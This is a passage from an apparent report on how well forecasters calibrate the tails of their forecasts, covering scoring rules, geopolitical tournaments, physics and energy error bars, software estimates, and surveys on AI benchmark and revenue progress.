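Average scores are not very sensitive to the far tail. Suppose the forecaster in the running example gives correct quantiles up to 95% but gives 55 years for both the 97.5% and 99% quantiles, when the right answers are 71 and 102. The forecast implies at most a 1% chance that the technology takes longer than 55 years, but the true chance is 4.4%. The average weighted interval score, with the Forecast Hub's 23 quantiles, gets worse by less than 1%.

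Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that all proper scoring rules have this limit. Under any such rule, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. For example, mixing a lognormal forecast with a one-in-a-million chance that the outcome comes from a power law hardly changes the average score, but far enough out, the power law accounts for nearly all the remaining probability.

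The choice of score also matters when an outcome lands in the tail. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a case count. The first has a mean of 60 and a 95% quantile of 118. The second is narrower but higher, with a mean of 80 and a 95% quantile of 128. If the count turns out to be 190, the first forecast gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because its tail is slightly fatter. The second gets the better weighted interval score because its quantiles are closer to 190. The 2022 *Correction* to the paper gives the interval scores as 88.9 for the second forecast and 105.3 for the first, where lower is better. A hospital planning beds would probably prefer the interval score, while an analyst who wants to know which forecaster understood the tail might prefer the logarithmic one.

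Allen and colleagues propose testing the tail directly, by checking whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as the forecasts implied and whether those that pass it go as far beyond it as the forecasts implied. In the running example, if 1,000 technologies had the same forecast, about 54 should take more than 50 years and about 11 of those should take more than 100. If 54 took more than 50 years but 25 took more than 100, the forecaster would have been right about how often long delays happen but would have badly underestimated how long they last.

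They applied the test to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. Two statistical methods for correcting the raw forecasts had average scores within about 1% of each other. The one with the slightly better score used a distribution with tails that were too thin, so its forecasts of heavy rain were unreliable. The other used a distribution designed for extremes and was far more reliable in the tail. Both would have passed ordinary calibration checks. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for poor tail calibration during model training.

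The highest threshold in the rainfall study was about the 99.5% quantile, which leaves roughly 400 cases beyond it, and fewer independent ones, since a storm can hit many stations on the same day. No technology forecaster will have a record like that. With 50 resolved forecasts like the one in the running example, a scorer should expect about three waits of more than 50 years and a roughly even chance of at least one of more than 100. Those few cases could show that a forecaster is badly wrong about how often long waits happen, but they would give very little evidence of how long the longest waits can be.

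## The record in world politics and technology

Researchers can now compare many thousands of forecasts made outside the laboratory with what happened, but very few of those forecasts are quantiles of fat-tailed quantities. The best records in world politics are probabilities for events. In science and technology they are mostly ranges, sometimes with no stated probability that the range would contain the true value.

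### Probabilities in a large tournament

The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's research group, won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, which stopped funding the four rival groups after two years. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's members made on 344 questions over three years. They excluded the superforecasters. About two-thirds of the questions were yes/no, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. The others listed several possible outcomes or asked for probabilities under two different conditions.

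Forecasters in the tournament had to give every outcome a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%. Under this fixed-value format, questions about a quantity had to use a threshold or a set of ranges, and forecasters could not answer with a quantile.

Moore and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability. They treated the outcome each forecaster thought most likely as the prediction, and the probability the forecaster gave it as the confidence. Average confidence was 65.4%, and 63.3% of the predictions were correct.

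| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly lowered people's confidence, while teamwork mostly made them more accurate. The training took an hour, and its effect lasted through the forecasting year, which was about nine months long.

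Forecasters made larger errors at the extremes than these averages show. Events they called 95% likely failed to happen 10% of the time, twice as often as forecast. They claimed certainty in 7.8% of forecasts, and 16% of those were wrong. People who were certain soon after a question opened did especially badly. Moore and colleagues compare them to baseball players who swing for a home run and risk striking out.

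The scoring rule gave forecasters little reason to avoid this. Someone who believes an event is 95% likely expects a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.0475 if they report 95%, and 0.05 if they report 100%. But the difference between a 1-in-20 chance and no chance matters a great deal to anyone who cares about tails.

An overconfidence of two points is much smaller than in the laboratory studies. The fixed-value format is not a good explanation, since the people who guessed strangers' weights for Moore and Schatz also gave probabilities and were badly overconfident. The tournament's forecasters were well educated and motivated, most spent several hours a week on the task, and they regularly saw their scores. Moore and colleagues suspect that the clear scoring and prompt feedback mattered, but they can't tell which conditions were responsible. Even the people who worked alone without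 training were only about 4 points overconfident, and more years of experience didn't improve anyone's calibration. No group answered in quantiles, so the tournament can't be used to compare formats.

### What event probabilities leave out

The record also provides very little evidence about the size of extreme events. The organisers avoided events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely, which excluded questions that would have tested the forecasters' extreme quantiles. Questions stayed open for only 114 days on average, which left little time for a slow process to go badly wrong.

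The gap is clearest for casualties. Like the two pandemic forecasters in the earlier example, people can agree on the chance that deaths will pass a threshold but disagree enormously about how far past it the toll will go. Even if they were all perfectly calibrated on the threshold, a relief agency would not know whom to believe about the size of the disaster. This is the part of Taleb's criticism of such tournaments that can't be rebutted with evidence on calibration.

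A questioner could get closer by asking about several thresholds, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Forecasters would have to give the upper thresholds probabilities of a few percent or less, the range where the Good Judgment Project's record is weakest.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Longer records are rare, partly because many historical long-range forecasts are too imprecise to score, as the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy has pointed out. One exception comes from Tetlock, who asked small groups of professionals about nuclear proliferation and national borders in 1988 and 1997. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared their answers with events up to 2022.

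The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave the chance of border changes and secessions. This was again the fixed-value format, but asking about three periods gives three points on the curve of possible dates, like the fixed-year questions in the survey of AI researchers.

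Specialists in proliferation forecast it better than the other forecasters did. When they gave a proliferation event less than a 50% chance, it happened 2% of the time, compared with 4% for the others. When they gave it more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, the specialists were no better than anyone else, and both groups gave probabilities that were too low on average. They had rushed through the task, spending about a minute on each country.

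The forecasters were good at ranking countries by risk. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a commentary on the study, reports a standard measure of this, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that didn't. For proliferation over 25 years, it was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists, where guessing would give 0.5. The commentary suggests that the questions were probably fairly easy and the participants unusually able. But a forecaster can correctly rank Pakistan above Sweden and still give every country a probability that is much too low.

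The answer scale made low probabilities hard to judge. It ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and Tetlock and colleagues had told people to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Suppose a forecaster thought a country had a 4% chance of testing a weapon in any five-year period. The chance would be 8% over ten years and 18% over 25, so the forecaster would have entered 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A reader would conclude that the forecaster saw no danger in the first five years.

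Forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. If a country has a 10% chance of testing a weapon in each five-year period, the chance is 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people who began at 10% or more raised their answers for longer periods by too little. An analyst who read dates off those answers would get a median that is too late and a late tail that is too long, so the fixed-value format can exaggerate a tail when the value is a date. Some forecasters might have expected the risk to fall, however, which would justify smaller increases.

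In 1997, the group also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table gives the average answers.

| Forecasters | Within 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

A constant risk of 5% per decade would give 12% over 25 years, 23% over 50 and 40% over 100, which is close to the specialists' answers. A constant risk of 13% per decade would give 75% over a century, far more than the 42% the others gave. Some of that gap could come from averaging people with very different views, but the others seem to have raised their first answer too little for the longer period.

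No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Forecasters who dismiss a rare disaster will usually score well over a quarter of a century, whether or not they were right to dismiss it.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes forecasters much more than the Brier score does for giving a tiny probability to an event that then happens. It would also have discouraged false certainty in the Good Judgment Project. Neither score accounts for the size of the event.

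### Error bars in physics

Physicists have published measurements with error bars for more than a century, and they can check those error bars against later, better measurements. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes how Henrion and Fischhoff did this in 1986 for constants such as the speed of light. They counted how often a new value fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. On a bell curve, that distance marks the 1% and 99% quantiles, so the surprise index should have been 2%, but it was between about 10% and 40%.

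Reporting a standard deviation is close to a fixed-probability format, because on a bell curve it implies every quantile. But the physicists calculated their own error bars without a questioner, for other experts, on quantities they had measured themselves. This makes the usual explanations for overconfidence in laboratory studies, such as confusing instructions or a wish to sound informative, less plausible here. The physicists seem to have allowed for the errors they knew about and missed others, such as a flaw in the apparatus.

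Shlyakhter proposed a curve for this pattern in 1994. It assumes that each error follows a bell curve, but that the true standard deviation is larger than the reported one by an unknown ratio that varies from case to case. Ratios near 1 are the most likely, and their spread above 1 depends on a parameter u, which roughly compares unsuspected errors with those people allowed for. If u is zero, the curve is an ordinary bell curve. Shlyakhter and his colleagues found that a u of about 1 fitted physical and environmental measurements, and a u of about 3 fitted projections of population and energy use. The table shows what the curve implies.

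| Size of error | Bell curve (u = 0) | Measurements (u = 1) | Projections (u = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 reported standard deviations | 5% | 25% | almost 50% |
| More than 2.3 (the surprise index) | 2% | 19% | 42% |
| More than 10 | practically never | 0.02% | 3% |

Mixing thin-tailed curves of different widths produces a much fatter tail than any of them has alone. If the technology forecaster in the running example, with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 1, were as overprecise on the log scale as the physicists were about their measurements, the correct 95% quantile would be about 210 years instead of 52.

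### Energy projections with unlabelled ranges

Shlyakhter and colleagues also examined 382 projections of American energy demand in 1990, which the US Department of Energy had published in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each projection covered a fuel or a type of use and gave a reference value, a lower value and an upper value. The department didn't state how likely demand was to fall between the lower and upper values, so these ranges resemble surprise bounds. Anyone scoring them had to decide what probability they represented.

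Shlyakhter and colleagues assumed that each range was a 68% interval, which puts each bound one standard deviation from the reference value. They called this choice conservative, since the projections would look even worse if the ranges were meant to hold 90% of outcomes. For 67 of the 382 projections (18%), actual demand missed the reference value by more than ten times the distance to the bound on that side. The curve with a u of 3 describes most of the errors well, but it implies that only about 3% of projections would miss by that much, so the actual tail was even fatter.

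These misses are surprising under any reasonable reading of the ranges. For a bell curve to put 18% of errors beyond ten half-widths, each range would need to have only an 11% chance of containing the outcome. The department is unlikely to have meant its ranges that way.

All the projections were for the same year in the same country, so a single shock, such as the fall in oil prices in 1986, could have made many of them wrong together. The error measure also becomes very large when a published bound lies very close to the reference value, which may explain some of the worst ratios. The ranges were still at fault, though, because a planner who relied on such a bound would have been badly misled.

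The later projections, made with only three years to go, were more accurate than the earlier ones and had narrower ranges. The errors relative to those ranges followed much the same distribution as before. The forecasters apparently knew that their uncertainty was shrinking but underestimated it to a similar degree at every stage.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter calculated the average loss for a planner who relied on the narrow ranges and whose losses grow with the square of the error. It was 668 times what the planner would have expected from a bell curve, and about 2,000 times what the planner would have expected from a triangular distribution with the bounds as hard limits. The 67 worst projections account for 98% of the total loss. Hammitt and Shlyakhter worry that planners who trust such ranges will spend too little on finding out more, because they see almost no chance that new information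 would change their minds.

Experts don't always underestimate the upper tail. Hammitt and Shlyakhter mention a 1989 study by Hawkins and Evans in which industrial hygienists estimated chemical workers' exposure. The hygienists' 90% quantiles were reasonably accurate, but their medians were much too high. An analyst who had checked only the medians would have dismissed the 90% quantiles too, though they were the most useful estimates for protecting workers. The hygienists were describing how exposure varied among workers in an existing industry, which is easier than forecasting future events.

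### Expert ranges for energy costs

Studies of energy technology have asked experts for quantiles of future costs. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared such forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. They also tested simple statistical models that extend past trends either over time or with the amount of a technology installed. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer to it. Nearly all forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress.

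Expert forecasts of wind power costs changed greatly between 2015 and 2020. For *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, Wiser and colleagues (2016) surveyed 163 specialists in 2015. Their median forecast was that costs would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and by 35% to 41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. They saw a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than 40% by 2030, and a 10% chance that they would fall by more than half by 2050. Costs then fell far faster than the specialists had expected. Specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be about half the level forecast in the first survey.

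Half of the earlier median forecast for 2050 would be a fall of roughly 70% from the 2014 level, well beyond the fall that the first group had given a 10% chance. Within five years, the central forecast had moved outside the old 80% interval. That would happen to a well-calibrated group less than one time in five, so a single case is suggestive but not conclusive, and the first group could still turn out to be right about 2050.

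Both studies used the fixed-probability format, and neither asked a comparable group of experts to assign probabilities to fixed costs. They are good evidence that experts' quantiles were too close together on real forecasts with money at stake, but they don't show whether a different question would have produced wider ones. Costs also fell further than the experts expected, so the experts had neglected the low-cost tail. Widening the forecasts only toward delay and overspending would not have corrected this.

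### Fixing the range in software projects

The Norwegian software researcher Magne Jørgensen has compared the formats more directly. Software companies often ask for the minimum and maximum effort a job could need, with 90% confidence. *Better sure than safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, 2004) found that these ranges were much too narrow in real projects.

In *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* (2004), Jørgensen instead fixes the range and asks for its probability. The estimator first gives the most likely effort and is then asked how likely the actual effort is to fall between, for example, half and double that figure. Jørgensen found that software professionals' confidence matched their results better when they answered this way.

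One reason may be that estimators can easily check a range fixed as a ratio against experience, for example by counting how many of twenty old projects used between half and double the planned effort. Searching memory for "the 90% range" is much harder. The method works only if estimators do think about old projects, and they have little to count if their company keeps no record of its estimates.

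The alternative still needs extra questions when the tail is fat. The forecaster in the running example would give a range of 5 to 20 years a 51% chance, but an analyst would not learn how the other 49% divides between early and late arrivals. Asking separately for the chances of more than double and more than four times the estimate would show how the late arrivals are distributed, and this forecaster would answer 24% and 8%.

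### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One large tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, did collect quantiles. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and many related shorter-term quantities. They received rewards for accuracy and for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

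Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and participants revised their individual forecasts after more debate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes, calls them the gold standard for that purpose but warns that they are not necessarily correct.

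By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate and far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and both favour simple rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but not by enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

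Participants were too optimistic about climate technology but underestimated progress in AI. The last column of the table shows how wide a lognormal forecast with the stated median would have needed to be for its 90% interval to just include the outcome.

| Quantity in 2024 | Group | Median forecast | Outcome | Missed by a factor of | Log standard deviation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | Superforecasters | $4.50 | $7.50 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
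| | Experts | $3.50 | $7.50 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | Superforecasters | 0.32 | 0.01 | 32 | 2.1 |
| | Experts | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 2.5 |

The hydrogen miss is modest for a fat-tailed quantity. A forecaster with the same median as the experts and a 95% quantile of $7.50 would have had a 90% interval from about $1.60 to $7.50, which doesn't seem unreasonably wide for a young technology. The IEA's *Breakthrough Agenda Report 2025* (2025) attributes part of the recent gap between clean and fossil hydrogen to inflation and to slower deployment than people expected. A forecaster could have imagined both causes in 2022 without expecting them.

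The carbon-capture miss is much larger. A superforecaster with the group's median and a log standard deviation of 1, which is already fairly wide, would have given an outcome of 0.01 million tonnes or less a chance of about 1 in 4,000. Widening the forecast in both directions wouldn't have been sensible, because a lognormal wide enough to include the outcome would also have given a 5% chance to more than 10 million tonnes. The forecast needed a long tail on the low side only. A separate question about the low bound might have led forecasters to include one, since the obvious way for the total to be surprisingly small is for the planned plants to open late or not at all.

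The tournament asked participants for quantiles, which could settle whether they had allowed for this. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses their 5% and 95% quantiles for the cost of large computing projects. But the institute's account of the climate questions compares the outcomes only with the medians and gives no hit rate for the quantiles. An outcome 32 times smaller than a median is strong evidence that the median was too high, but two people with that median could have had 5% quantiles of 0.2 and 0.005, and the outcome would have fallen below only the first.

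A hit rate over the resolved questions would also be a rough measure. Only some of the 38 concern quantities, and delays, high interest rates and inflation could have pushed several of the climate answers in the same direction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that tournaments are poorly suited to disasters whose outcomes arrive slowly. Tournaments are also poorly suited to most upper quantiles. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030, including new ones on hydrogen, carbon capture and the share of electricity from sun and wind. The participants gave their quantiles for these questions eight years in advance, so counting the outcomes outside the 5% and 95% quantiles would be a much harder test than the one in 2024.

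## The record in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of climate technology. Many resolve within a year, and some forecasters gave intervals or whole distributions as well as medians. But one strong model can raise many of the forecasted scores at once, so even a long survey contains few independent tests.

### Medians and 80% intervals for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Participants could add an 80% interval to each forecast. Most of the 421 participants worked in or studied AI, usually with five years of experience or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

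| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
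| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but the FrontierMath result was partly luck. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors largely cancelled in the overall median.

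Forecasts for Cybench were further off than those for any other benchmark. Few participants explained their answers. Of those who did, some had not extended the existing trend, and others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny.

The intervals did surprisingly well. Over the seven questions, 702 of the 906 valid intervals contained the outcome, a hit rate of 77%. In the laboratory studies, single 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, and the experts who used the four-step method reached 68%. But only about 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval, and those who volunteered one probably knew more about forecasting than the rest. The 906 intervals also concern only seven outcomes, so the figure could easily have been much lower in a year with one more shock. (Epoch AI raised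 the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the hit rate for that question may refer to the lower score.)

The hit rate also varied with how accurate forecasters' central estimates were. It was 87% for RE-Bench and 58% for revenue, although similar people answered both questions in the same format. Intervals that may have been about right for a normal year were too narrow for one in which revenue grew almost fivefold.

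The survey's 2026 edition can't add much to this record until the year is over.

### The outdated revenue baseline

The revenue question gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, but that figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Forecasters started from a number more than a quarter too low, much as LEAP's panellists did when they forecast AI's share of American work hours. This time the outcome is known, so we can estimate how much the error worsened the forecasts.

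The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the printed baseline. If forecasters were applying a growth multiple, the correct baseline would have raised their median to about $22 billion. Epoch AI more cautiously estimated at most $19.2 billion, because many of the participants who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Measured as a ratio, about a quarter to a half of the miss came from the old baseline, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

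Some people may have forecast the year's total revenue instead of December's annualised rate, which would have given a lower number. Of the 33 participants who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used the annualised rate and two clearly used the yearly total. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, pointed out that the printed baseline was an annualised rate, so anyone who multiplied it would have reached the same answer under either reading.

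Other baselines in the survey were also unreliable. The organisers updated the SWE-bench Verified figure only several weeks after the survey opened, and some people who gave low forecasts were still reasoning from the old score of 55% when o3 had reached about 72%. The 25% baseline for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own testing, but the outcome was determined by Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored about 19%. Organisers could reduce these errors by giving the date and source of each baseline and asking forecasters whether they have seen a newer one.

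### A platform that limited the width of forecasts

One of the largest misses in AI forecasting came from forecasters who gave full probability distributions. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to a proper scoring rule. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

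*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the outcomes. The forecasters expected the MATH record to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. Both outcomes lay in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on resistance to deliberately misleading images, but the forecasters had given both of these results a reasonable chance.

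The 50.3% score came out on 30 June, the day the question resolved, so the same forecast would have looked far better if the question had resolved a day earlier. When a quantity moves in jumps, the size of a miss on a fixed date depends partly on luck. Asking when the score would pass 50% would have measured the error more fairly. The forecasters had expected that to happen by about 2025, three years too late.

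Hypermind's interface capped the standard deviation that forecasters could enter on some questions, so they could not always submit distributions as wide as they wanted. Lifland, who took part, wrote in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD so low???" He later estimated a 40% chance that the outcome would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the limit.

The limit can't explain the miss on MATH, because Lifland had not used all the width the platform allowed. He said he would probably have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, as forecasters can on Metaculus, but he thought there was a 90% chance that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95% quantile.

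Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used a tool without such limits. They forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the score reached in 2022 was already at about their 75% quantile. In a forecast for 2022, it would presumably have been much further into the upper tail.

One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested how the forecasters might have arrived at wider tails. Researchers had tried very few systems on MATH when the contest opened, so nobody knew how much a serious attempt could achieve. On an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. The reader thought the forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was hindsight.

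The forecasts for June 2023 give some idea of how forecasting changed after one shock. The MATH record reached 69.6%, within Hypermind's distribution, but MMLU reached 86.4%, far above it. Steinhardt had also registered his own forecasts, and the outcomes fell at his 41% and 66% quantiles. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. A participant in the Hypermind contest suspected that the platform's display of the current score had pulled less informed forecasters' predictions down.

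### Low probabilities for what happened

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked for forecasts on MATH and MMLU, and on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. It also asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute later calculated the probability that each of the two groups of forecasters had given to each outcome.

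| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One low probability for something that happens is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but four are stronger evidence. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the questions are related, because fast progress in language models makes all four outcomes more likely. If a single cause determined all four, the chance of them all happening would be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The actual chances implied by the forecasts lie between these extremes, so the evidence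 against the superforecasters is considerable and the evidence against the experts is moderate.

The experts gave the outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Both groups answered the same questions in the same format, so the format can't explain the difference. The superforecasters apparently knew less about the state of the field. In the first round, their 95% quantile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although a system had scored 50.3% around the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

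The AI Digest survey also asked participants for the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' potential to cause harm in several areas during 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. Many participants had doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat. They were probably right, but the rating could also rise if a model gave substantial help to people with only basic training, which happened.

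### The expert panel's quantiles

LEAP has asked its panellists for quantiles since 2025, and some of their medians are already out of date. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

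This benchmark is a coarse measure. A reader noted that the problem set in use had only 15 problems, and that the leading models had each solved one and three between them. The median forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to one extra problem, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth nearly seven points, so a forecast of the score needs a wide interval even when the trend is well understood.

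Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task that an AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The length is the time a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. On a logarithmic scale, that was nearly 90% of the growth the median expert expected for the rest of 2026, and it came less than three weeks after the survey opened.

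These misses are in the centre of the forecast. We can learn less about its tails from the panel's answers, because LEAP usually asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles and fits a standard curve through them. Counting outcomes could show whether half of them fall between the 25% and 75% quantiles, but it couldn't test a 95% quantile that forecasters never gave.

The same limit applies to the panel's forecast of artificial general intelligence, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert put the 25% quantile at 2039 and the median at 2050. A government preparing for an early arrival would care most about the 5% quantile. A lognormal through the experts' two dates, counted from 2026, puts it in the early 2030s, but that estimate comes from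 the curve rather than the experts.

Panellists' forecasts have at least moved in the direction of events. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The average rating rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters and by 0.20 among experts. Three-quarters of the group changed their rating by one level or less.

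### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts' estimates, made that August and September, of the chance that AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to solve one. The median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

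The first solution came about a year later, when an internal OpenAI system showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines and several independent programs had checked it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and that a separate check on university computers found no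 errors.

The median expert gave a 10% chance of a solution by 2027, so this miss is milder than the one on MATH. But most of that 10% was for 2027 itself. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, a lognormal through the 10% and 60% points has a median of about 11 years and a log standard deviation of about 1.2. This distribution gives about a 2.5% chance that AI would solve a problem within a year of the survey. Spreading the 10% evenly over the period gives about 4%.

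The near-term answers look much like a base rate. If mathematicians solve one of the problems every 25 years on average, the chance of another solution is 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The median expert's figures were 10% and 20%, and many of the panellists with low forecasts cited the single solution in 25 years. That rate reflects what people achieved without much help from AI. Using it for AI assumes that the next few years will resemble the past, and the panellists disagreed about that.

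The experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave 95% and the bottom tenth 10%. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem and roughly right about the date, although a different company solved it. Many with low forecasts thought the existing kind of AI could not produce the new concepts required.

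Some low answers may have reflected the wording of the question instead of panellists' views of the technology. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many panellists argued that this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. Someone who took "solve" to mean "win the prize" could have expected a proof in 2026 and still answered close to zero for 2027. As with the panel's vote-share question, a reader who sees only the median can't tell how each panellist interpreted the question.

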